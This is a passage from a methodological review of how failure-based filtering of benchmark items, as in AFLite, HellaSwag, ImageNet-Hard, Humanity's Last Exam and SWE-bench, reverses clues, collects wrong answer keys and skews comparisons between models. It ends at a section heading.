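Gardner and colleagues find it "somewhat unsatisfying" to filter out a whole item because one of its features is biased. For example, the word "nobody" in SNLI nearly always comes with the same label, so a filter might have to remove almost every item that contains it.

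They did find signs that filtering can work. They took SNLI items that another method, Dataset Cartography, had classed as ambiguous for a model, and balanced the labels. Far fewer words were linked to a label in this subset than in a random sample of the same size, and both weak and strong links had shrunk. This part of their analysis did not test AFLite, and they describe it as informal.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues turned the statistical test into a filter that builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, the filter finds the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects new items that would strengthen those links. Because it keeps checking the balance, it should be less likely than a single-pass filter to reverse the link between a feature and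 a label. But it controls only the features its designers list, such as single words, word pairs and sentence length. It can also be wasteful, and it rejected about 85% of the sentence pairs from a generator trained on SNLI.

They then retrained the generator to avoid the clues and combined its output with filtered SNLI data. A model trained on the result scored 82.8% on SNLI-hard, up from 80.3%, while its score on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. SNLI-hard is also a filtered set, made by removing items that a model could classify correctly from the second sentence alone. If that filter left some clues associated with the wrong label, any model that relies less on them will score higher on SNLI-hard, even if it understands the sentences no better.

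### A hard test set with scores below chance

Clues may have been reversed in the hard test set of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset. The team trained two small language models on 80% of the examples and measured their loss on the other 20%. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. They did this five times with different splits and averaged the results. The examples with the highest loss became the "hard test" set, and the ordinary test set came from the remainder.

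This procedure ranks the examples once and takes the top of the list. It doesn't retrain the models on what is left to see whether a clue has gone, so it could easily overshoot. The scores of a very simple model suggest that it did. This model averages the meanings of the words in a text and ignores their order. On two tasks where guessing gives 50%, it had these scores:

| Task | Ordinary test set | Hard test set |
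|---|---|---|
| Which of two situations is more pleasant | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Whether an action is clearly wrong | 62.9% | 44.0% |

The model scored six or seven points below chance on the hard sets, most likely because words that usually signal a pleasant situation or an acceptable action signal the opposite there. If the hard examples only lacked useful clues, or if the small models had failed them by chance, a new model would score about 50%. Each hard set has roughly 4,000 scenarios, so the gap is too large to be random variation.

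Wrong labels would also push the score below 50%, and the team gave the ordinary test set an extra round of label checks after splitting off the hard examples. The results for larger models are consistent with reversed clues but don't prove that explanation. RoBERTa, trained on the unfiltered ETHICS development set, scored 17 points lower on the hard set for the pleasantness task and 27 points lower for the other task. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 9 and 7 points lower. GPT-3 had less opportunity to learn the dataset's clues, but it also had less in common with the filter models, one of which was a compressed version of RoBERTa.

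### Clues that filtering left behind

Filters can also miss clues to the right answer. The SWAG paper predicts that subtle artifacts will remain in its dataset because its filtering classifier looked only at style. One of the paper's models chose the right ending about 43% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

The original filter had removed clues that its own classifier could use, but BERT, a stronger language model released soon afterwards, could use many that remained. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. It still scored 60.4% when it saw only the endings with their words in random order.

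Using BERT as the filter was not enough to fix this. Filtering SWAG's generated endings again with BERT as the classifier never brought BERT's accuracy below about 75%. The old language model's endings were too different from human writing, and the filter could only select from those endings. With endings from GPT, a better text generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

The team therefore built HellaSwag by using GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. At first, people scored only 60% on the questions based on video captions, because some of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, crowd workers marked the realistic ones and the team replaced them. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's rose from about 25% to 52% on the final test set.

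A wrong ending thus had to mislead BERT and look wrong to people, which favoured endings with flaws that people notice but BERT missed. Some of these flaws show only when the ending is read with the question, as the builders intended. Others, such as a nonsensical phrase, are visible in the ending alone, so a later model that detects them can rule out the ending without reading the question.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found many flaws of this kind. They had a language model label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, and checked a sample against human judgements. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible, such as a recommendation to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. They also found language errors in the wrong endings of 69% of questions and in the right endings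 of 24%. Much of that gap could come from each question having three wrong endings and only one right one. If every ending had a 24% chance of an error, independently of the others, 56% of questions would have an error in at least one wrong ending.

Removing the question left an average of 68% of the models' choices unchanged. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the question and 64.6% without it. In one comparison, all ten models correctly answered the same 18% of questions without seeing them. Memorization is unlikely to explain the unchanged choices, since many were wrong.

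These results show that HellaSwag still contains many clues, but not that filtering created them. Showing that would require a comparison with the unfiltered endings, and Chizhov and colleagues attribute the clues mainly to the outdated model that wrote the endings. In the same study, Gemma scored 58.9% on WinoGrande with the question and 49.8% without it, where guessing gives 50%. This much better result is weak evidence about AFLite, because WinoGrande's answers are single words, which offer few clues on their own.

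### Matching images on a noisy measurement

Selection can also distort a comparison between two datasets. ImageNet's builders collected photographs through search engines and kept those that a clear majority of annotators agreed matched the proposed label. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in a similar way to see whether models would do equally well on it. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who accepted its label, and chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the originals. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

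Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this gap to noise in the matching. They compared it to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and match the rigged coins perfectly, but another ten flips would show the difference. Recht's team had only about ten annotators per image, so some of the new images seemed to match only because they happened to get generous annotators.

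To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to 40 new annotators each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the earlier measurements. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy gap remained unexplained.

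Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, interpreted the case causally. An image and its label both affect how many annotators accept the pair, so selection frequency is a collider. They argue that matching on this frequency makes the image and the label spuriously dependent, and that this "may explain" the lower scores, but they did not measure the dependence. ImageNet's own builders had also selected images by much the same measure. If both test sets have this bias, it does not by itself explain why models do worse on one of them.

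Engstrom's explanation contains a different collider, the measured frequency, which depends on both how recognizable an image really is and chance in who annotated it. The original images were more recognizable on average because annotators had already screened them once. Among images with the same measured frequency, the new ones therefore tended to have more favorable annotators by chance. Matching thus linked an image's source dataset to its measurement error, which had been unrelated before.

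Using more annotators per image reduces the effect of chance. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on Recht's data with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. They use a simple model of the process to show that the matched set is always a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With one choice of values, the pool's share falls from 29% with ten annotators to 9% with forty, but it never reaches zero.

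## Why sets of hard items collect wrong answer keys

A failure filter keeps an item whether the model failed it because the item is hard or because the key is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, filtering raised the share of wrong keys and created an association between wrong keys and easier items among the retained items. The higher share of wrong keys makes good models look worse than they are. The association is the collider bias, and it misleads anyone who uses the retained set to study what makes items hard, because many of the items that seem hard for no visible reason have a wrong key.

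Researchers have measured the enrichment far more often than the association. They can measure enrichment just by checking answer keys in the pool and in the retained set, but the association also requires a record of another property of the same items, such as question type.

### Counting wrong labels in ImageNet

Two teams have relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so a researcher can apply any failure filter and count the wrong labels among the images it keeps. Guo (2026) did this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* with 103 public image classifiers. Guo looked for a pattern in the failures of 66 supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, then tested it on 36 classifiers of other kinds.

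The main results rely on ReImageNet, a relabelling in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. It counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong, meaning that the label's class is not among the boxed objects. Under ReaL, an older relabelling in which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, the figure is 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so many of these judgments are debatable.

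A single ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 supervised classifiers failed the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a definite verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label (69% according to ReaL). Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers recognized, which is the kind of image that someone building a hard test wants to find.

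### Why wrong labels take over

Guo uses a simple identity to explain this result:

**θ = π × c / f**

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that the filter keeps, f is the share of all images that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images it keeps. From a pool of N images, the filter keeps f × N, of which π × c × N have a wrong label. Dividing the second number by the first gives θ.

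For the filter that requires all 66 classifiers to fail, π is 11.1%, f is 3.7% and θ is 61%, so c must be about 21%. The filter removed about four fifths of the wrongly labelled images, but these still made up most of what remained because it also removed 98% of the correctly labelled ones. Whenever c is larger than f, wrong labels make up a larger share of the filtered set than of the original. To avoid this, a filter that keeps very few images must remove wrongly labelled images at least at the same rate as correctly labelled ones.

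Such a filter works much like a tool for finding label errors. To check this, Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the original label, a common way to search for mistakes. Guo then took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were images the filter had also kept.

### A curve for predicting the share of wrong labels

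As filters became stricter, c fell more slowly than f. Guo fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two, log c = a + β log f. Substituting this into the identity gives θ = π × eᵃ × f^(β − 1). A single fit to 462 filters gave a = 0.259 and β = 0.528, or roughly

**θ = 1.3 × π / f^0.47**

Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.39. For the single ResNet-50, this formula gives 28%, which matches the measurement. For the filter that requires all 66 classifiers to fail, it gives 68%, while the measured share is 61%. The formula summarizes the data but cannot hold in general, because it can exceed 100% for a very strict filter.

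How a builder makes the filter stricter matters somewhat, so Guo made separate fits. The factor per halving was 1.34 for adding classifiers, 1.49 for showing one classifier more random crops of each image, and only 1.24 for ImageNet-Hard's method, which tries 324 zoomed crops. With that many crops, one often shows an object that resembles the wrong label, and the classifier's answer then counts as correct.

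The separate fits predicted the results for new classifiers well. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for 213 filters made from 22 image-text models, which match pictures to written descriptions, and the same for 181 filters made from 14 models with very large training sets. But these tests used the same ImageNet pictures as the fit. The table shows how well the curve predicted results when Guo applied the filtering rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, and how well it predicted results on ImageNet-V2, the newer test set that Recht's team built.

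| Filter | Images kept | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28% | 32% |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
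| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The prediction is furthest off for ImageNet-A's rule, which lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. With fewer classes, the classifier fails on fewer images, so f drops. But the restriction seems to remove correctly and wrongly labelled images from the failures at about the same rate, so the share of wrong labels among the remaining failures hardly changes.

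Measured against a separate human relabelling of ImageNet-V2, the curve was right for the loosest filter and much too low for the strictest. When Guo used two AI models as judges and corrected for their known error rates, 53% of the strictest filter's images had wrong labels, and the corresponding prediction was 58%. Whether the prediction for the strictest filter is too low or too high therefore depends on how the labels are checked.

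CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, and only 0.8% of its labels disagree with the most common human vote. The strictest filters built from its best classifiers kept between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those had a wrong label. Over 200 filters, the curve was off by 10.1 points on average. The average was 4.7 points for filters that kept at least 50 pictures, so small samples explain part of the error. The rest is probably because the pictures are easy. A typical CIFAR-10 classifier fails about half of the wrongly labelled pictures, as on ImageNet, but it rarely fails the correctly labelled ones, so the filters keep few of them.

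The share of wrong labels among the images a classifier gets wrong also rises as classifiers improve. It is 18% for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 supervised classifiers. Guo points out that this mostly restates the curve, because a better classifier gets fewer images wrong. Still, builders who replace an old filter model with a strong one will usually raise the share of wrong labels in their set.

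### The link between wrong keys and other causes of failure

Another part of the study shows the collider bias itself. In VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it, which indicates disagreement but doesn't prove an error. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer, compared with 66% of the questions that six vision-language models all failed.

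The increase differs between types of question:

| Type of question | Disputed, all questions | Disputed, all six models fail | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is a number | 20% | 52% | 4.3 |
| Other open questions | 34% | 79% | 7.3 |

Before filtering, the odds of a disputed answer were 2.1 times as high for other open questions as for number questions. Afterwards they were 3.5 times as high, a bias factor of about 1.7. Guo did not calculate these odds ratios, but they follow from the published percentages. One likely reason for the increase is that models often miscount, so they fail many number questions whose official answer is fine. Someone who saw only the failed questions would overestimate how much more reliable the official answers are for number questions than for other open questions.

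This problem would also affect a study of difficulty. Among the filtered questions, disputed answers would lower a new model's score more on the other open questions than on the number questions, so counting could look like less of a weakness than it is.

The choice of filter also affects which images count as "hard". Among the correctly labelled images that ImageNet-A's rule kept, the labelled object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images in the same classes. ImageNet-Hard's rule kept almost no small objects, because one of its 324 crops usually zooms in on them. A researcher might conclude that small objects cause classifiers to fail, or that they never do, depending on which set they looked at.

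### Checks on the released benchmarks

Applying a published rule to ImageNet's validation images shows the rule's effect, but the real benchmarks came from other image collections, and their builders removed some bad items by hand. Guo therefore checked two of the benchmarks directly and got very different results.

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images, and about half come from ImageNet's validation set. ReImageNet gives a definite verdict on 5,464 of these, and for 32% of those, every label the benchmark accepts is wrong. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Nobody had relabelled the images from other sources, so Guo asked a volunteer to check a sample of 200. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 and found a wrong label in 41% of them.

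The same volunteer checked 200 images from ImageNet-A, reached a decision on 140, and found wrong labels in 10% of those. The rate for ImageNet as a whole is 11.1%, so the check found no measurable enrichment of wrong labels in the released ImageNet-A. After applying the filter, its builders had asked people to select clear images of a single object, which may have removed most of the wrong labels. But the volunteer missed 29% of the wrong labels in a small test with known answers. Correcting for this raises the ImageNet-A estimate to 14%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 25%. In ImageNet's validation set, 6.5% of the labels in the same 200 classes are wrong, so the data don't rule out a twofold enrichment. ImageNet-A's images also came from the web, and nobody knows how many of the candidate images had wrong labels before filtering.

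AdVQA is stronger counter-evidence. Its builders asked people to fool a model with questions about photographs, and kept the questions that succeeded. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, but it had fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%. Guo's explanation is that AdVQA's builders accepted a question only after at least two people confirmed that it could be answered from the photograph. This is plausible, but Guo proposed it only after seeing the result, and the two sets also differ in their photographs and question writers.

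### What correct labels do to scores

On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the best of the 103 classifiers scored 62.5% with the original labels. Guo rescored it in two ways. One of them, lenient scoring, accepts the original label and any other class that ReImageNet found in the image. This raised the score by 8.0 points, to 70.5%. Lenient scoring can never lower a score, because it only adds accepted answers.

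Strict scoring accepts only the classes that are really in the image. On the 4,767 images that contain at least one ImageNet class, it raised the same classifier's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifier gained about 9 points on images where it had been right and the label wrong, but lost about 8 points on images where it had matched a wrong label by naming something that wasn't there. Classifiers trained on ImageNet probably learn some of its labelling mistakes. Overall, wrong labels had raised this classifier's score almost as much as they had lowered it, and lenient scoring corrects only the right answers that were marked wrong.

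The order of the models changed little. Guo measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Under strict scoring, tau was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. On a sample from the whole benchmark, with lenient scoring and corrections from AI judges, tau was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

One comparison between groups of models was less stable. Guo compared each model's score on ImageNet-Hard with the score expected from its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The 22 image-text models averaged 3.7 points below expectation with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. On the half with human corrections, they stayed below expectation, but the gap shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points. CLIP, the model used to filter ImageNet-Hard, is itself an image-text model, so wrong labels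 on the items it missed may lower the scores of similar models the most.

Bad labels also do not explain all of the difficulty. At least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 validation images, yet 444 of these images show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. The 36 classifiers not used in the filter averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on all validation images. The 444 images may also be easier because the check removed pictures with several objects, not just those with wrong labels.

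### Text benchmarks

For text and code, reviewers usually check only the published items, not the pool they were selected from. A high rate of wrong answer keys in a hard benchmark could come from the filter, or it could already be present in the pool, because expert questions are hard to write and check as well as to answer.

MMLU, a large, ordinary text benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, gives a rough point of comparison because its builders did not select questions by whether models failed them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 of its questions to an earlier relabelling, which had flagged errors in 6.25% of them.

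Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions, and its builders kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed all 2,500. They judged 668 sound, repaired 1,143, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up about three quarters of the set, but not all of them have wrong keys. The experts sometimes repaired only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, and many uncertain questions may be fine.

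The team's test results provide an estimate of the share of questions with a real defect. On the questions whose wording or answer the experts changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the changes and between 43% and 52% after. For five of the seven, the gain on the full exam was 26% as large as the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the experts must have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions in this test.

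The higher scores do not independently prove that the new answers are right. As part of the review, Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times, and a question that strong models kept failing could go back to the experts. Experts made the final decision, but this procedure is more likely to catch a wrong key when the models' answers differ from it than when they match it, so its corrections will tend to raise the models' scores.

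*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a smaller check by choosing 99 physics questions from the exam based on their format and whether they needed several steps of reasoning. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. This rate is well above MMLU's, but the exam's questions were not drawn from MMLU, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. To measure that, someone would have to audit the questions that the builders rejected because models answered them correctly.

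Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, came closer to measuring enrichment in text. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was flawed. On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures, so a failure filter could easily collect more flawed questions than hard ones. The team did not inspect questions that every model "passed", so they would have missed any wrong key that all the models matched, and their error rates are lower bounds.

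### Code benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks. Each gives a model a code repository and a bug report, and the model writes a fix. Hidden tests serve as the answer key and accept or reject the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

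In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description omitted. One of these tasks had tests for three bugs but a description of only one.

If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the flawed tasks still make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and flaws are 3.6 times as common among the audited tasks as in the benchmark overall. If the other tasks are flawed at the same rate, there is no enrichment. The audit cannot settle this, because the engineers did not review those tasks. Models' success on them is not safe evidence that they are sound, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost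 impossible, and that models had seen some of the original fixes in training.

An earlier audit reached a much lower figure. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that all five leading submissions had failed, and judged 14 of those 40 (35%) invalid. They had selected a smaller share of the benchmark than OpenAI did, so Guo's curve would predict a higher rate of flaws. The reviewers' standards apparently made more difference than the strictness of the filter. Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, but they had to guess the rate for tasks that some submissions had solved.

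OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken, so the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

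This result shows that a benchmark can have many broken tasks even without a failure filter. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from the history of changes in software repositories, and OpenAI mentions no step that removed tasks models could solve. The tests in those repositories were written to check one particular change, so they can reject other correct solutions.

Besides tasks with wrong keys, the "broken" category includes tasks whose tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A failure filter would tend to remove such tasks, because models pass them easily. The best model passes 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 27–34% of the tasks are broken, it must pass at least 28–42% of the broken ones.

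### Items that every model fails

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. Twelve models all failed the same 695 items, and human reviewers found a defect in 27.8% of these. The defects included wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and scoring rules that would mark a correct response wrong. The reviewers did not confirm a defect in the rest, so failure by every model does not prove that an item is bad.

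The team also removed items that models could answer without the image and items that nearly all models solved. Of the 8,831 that remained, reviewers confirmed defects in 1,569, or 17.8%. The higher rate among the items that all twelve models failed suggests that defects are more common there, but those items also received more scrutiny, because failure by every model was one of five warning rules. Human reviewers saw an item only if it met one of these rules and at least three of five AI judges then called it defective. The 1,569 defects amount to 6.7% of the original pool, so the true rate in the pool is at least that high. Defects were therefore at most about four times as common among the items that all twelve models failed as in the pool.

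When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve models all missed, including one that refers to a missing figure and one whose correct option is garbled. No doctor has reviewed them, so the study describes them only as questions that need checking. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examines 27 items where every text-generating model disagreed with the reference answer. Some were mislabelled, but many compared two responses that reached the same correct result and differed only in formatting, so the key for those items recorded a matter of taste.

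Yuan and colleagues kept 96% of the items in ZeroBench, an image benchmark designed to make every current model fail. This was a larger share than for any other benchmark in their pool, although one would expect a benchmark designed this way to have many defects. Their AI judges may have missed defects in questions they could not solve themselves.

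## Comparing models on items that one of them failed

When a dataset builder keeps only the items that one model failed, that model will usually score lower on them than other models of equal ability. Part of the difference is bad luck in the filtering run, which rerunning the model removes. The rest comes from weaknesses that few other models share, and these persist across reruns.

### Two equally able models

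Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of items correctly with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.4. Both score 70% on the whole pool. A builder runs A once and keeps the items it fails. These are 10% of the easier items (6% of the pool) and 60% of the harder ones (24% of the pool), so four in five retained items are harder ones. On a fresh run, each model's expected score is

**0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%**

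This comparison is fair. Both models score 20 points lower than on the pool, because the filter has enriched the set with harder items.

If the builder reports A's answers from the filtering run instead, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. The same happens if A's answers are deterministic, since a second run only repeats the first. If A's developer then released a successor that was no better than A but made its mistakes on different items, the successor would score about 50%, and the developer could announce a 50-point improvement.

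A's rise from 0% to 50% on a fresh run is regression to the mean. B's answers were not used to select the items, so the selection did not favor items that B failed by chance.

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam also used a failure filter, so it is exposed to this problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) attributes the low but non-zero scores on the finished set to random variation in the models' answers, and warns that small score increases near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

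### Weaknesses that a rerun does not remove

In the first example, A and B found the same items hard. Suppose instead that each has a blind spot. In a pool of 1,000 items, A always fails a certain 100, B always fails a different 100, and each model has an 80% chance of getting any other item right. Both score 72% on the pool. A filter that keeps only the items A failed retains about 280, including all 100 in A's blind spot but only about 20 of those in B's. On a fresh run of those items, A scores about 51% and B about 74%, so B leads by 23 points although the models are equally good on the full pool.

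A short derivation covers both examples. Let a be A's chance of answering a given item correctly, and b be B's. The filter keeps the item with probability 1 − a, and B's expected lead on it is b − a. B's lead on the retained set is therefore the pool average of (1 − a) × (b − a), divided by the average of 1 − a. If the two models are equally accurate on the pool, this simplifies to

**B's lead = (variance of a − covariance of a and b) / A's failure rate**

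The variance measures how much A's chances differ between items, and the covariance measures how closely B's chances follow them. In the first example, a and b are equal on every item, so the two terms cancel. If A is deterministic, a is either 0 or 1 on each item, which raises the variance from 0.06 to 0.21. The lead is then (0.21 − 0.06) / 0.30, or 50 points. A close relative of the filter model has nearly the same chances on each item, so it scores as badly as A or only slightly better.

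This kind of filter also causes collider bias. Suppose A's blind spot is unrelated to how hard items are for other models. A fails everything in the blind spot, and elsewhere fails 10% of the easier items and 60% of the harder ones. The odds ratio between an item being harder and being in the blind spot is 1 in the pool, but (1 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 1), or 0.17, in the retained set. Other models tested on this set would do unusually well on the topics in A's blind spot, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that these topics are easy.

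### A false gain from training

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports a real case of the false improvement. The project trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short programs print. The first exam consisted of 889 programs whose output the original model had failed to predict in four attempts. Under the exam's fixed settings, the original model got 12 of them right (1.3%). After one round of training, four separately trained versions averaged 13%.

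Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without looking at the original model's answers. The original model scored 8.3% on it, and the versions from the first round of training averaged 8.7%. Schröder concludes that the first round's gain on the old exam came largely from how the exam was selected.

Rerunning the original model would not have revealed this, because it gave the same answers every time, but training changes many answers more or less at random. When Schröder retrained four of the versions on the same data with a different random seed, average accuracy hardly changed, but the individual answers did. In one pair, 87 programs were right only in one version and 57 only in the other. Such gains and losses roughly cancel on an ordinary exam, but on the first exam the original model had only 12 right answers and 877 wrong ones, so random changes could produce many more gains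 than losses.

Later rounds of training produced real gains, raising the average on the new exam to 13.8% and then 16.7%. Over all three rounds, scores rose 8 points on the new exam and 23 on the old one. The new exam also covers more kinds of programs, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

### Filtering test sets with 18 different models

The most extensive study of this unfairness is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021). They used AFLite to filter the evaluation data of four tasks: SNLI and MNLI, which are similar datasets of sentence pairs, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

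Because AFLite's classifiers depend on how a language model represents each item, the team repeated the filtering with 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They trained the classifiers only on training items, then used them to remove easy evaluation items. For evaluation, they trained separate copies of the models from those used for filtering, and averaged the results over several random seeds. The unfairness they found therefore can't come from reusing the filtering run's answers.

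Stronger filter models produced sets that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two common-sense tasks remained well above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better when the filter model was stronger, perhaps because weak filter models select items that can't be solved with the simple rules weak models rely on.

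The ranking of the models depended heavily on which model filtered the data, even excluding cases where a model was tested on a set filtered by its own base model. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong models scrambled the order. On the common-sense tasks, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues reply that some of this instability is expected. A strong filter leaves mostly items that are hard for every model, so all scores approach chance. On MNLI and SNLI, scores were between about 35% and 45%, and a few lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking. An unstable ranking therefore does not by itself show that a filter is unfair to any particular model.

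When the filter used the same base model as the model under test, that model fell several places in the ranking. This happened to all but the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. This second result is harder to attribute to noise, because random reshuffling would pull down the models at the top but also push up many of those near the bottom.

The five people who labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI also agreed less often on the items that survived filtering. Agreement fell further as the filter model got stronger, even though stronger filter models did not consistently keep fewer of these items. Some disputed items may have wrong keys, and others may be ambiguous or easy to misread. Comparisons between models then depend largely on the items whose labels people dispute most.

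In a later workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, which rewords existing items to fool a model. This method could also make the ranking depend on which model was chosen, and they advised researchers to "tread carefully".

### Questions that people write to fool a model

Some dataset builders ask people to write new items that a model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to create ANLI, a test of whether a model can judge if one text follows from another. Writers saw a passage and a target label, then tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. If they succeeded, other people checked the label. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, which made up 18% of the writers' attempts in the first of three rounds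 and 8% in the second.

In the first round, writers faced a single BERT model, which scores 0% on the resulting test set by design. In the second and third rounds, they faced several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, and each attempt was tested on one picked at random. An item that fooled one model did not necessarily fool the others, so the models could score above zero. They still scored only 19.3% and 20.4%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues infer that writers had found weaknesses of this class of models, not just quirks of a single one.

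In their round 3 results, a BERT model trained on data from the first two rounds scored 33.4%, while a RoBERTa model trained on slightly different data scored 20.4%. But the RoBERTa model was better on ordinary MNLI (about 91% compared with 86%) and on ANLI's first round (71% compared with 57%), where BERT had been the target. Anyone who looked only at round 3 would have picked the weaker model.

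Phang and colleagues trained their own models only on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance, and the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, although this copy had not been used to collect the data. They found a milder form of this pattern in AdversarialQA, a reading test whose writers tried to fool BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT or RoBERTa. Only two of the models they evaluated had been targets in either dataset, so they draw no firm conclusion.

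### A randomized comparison

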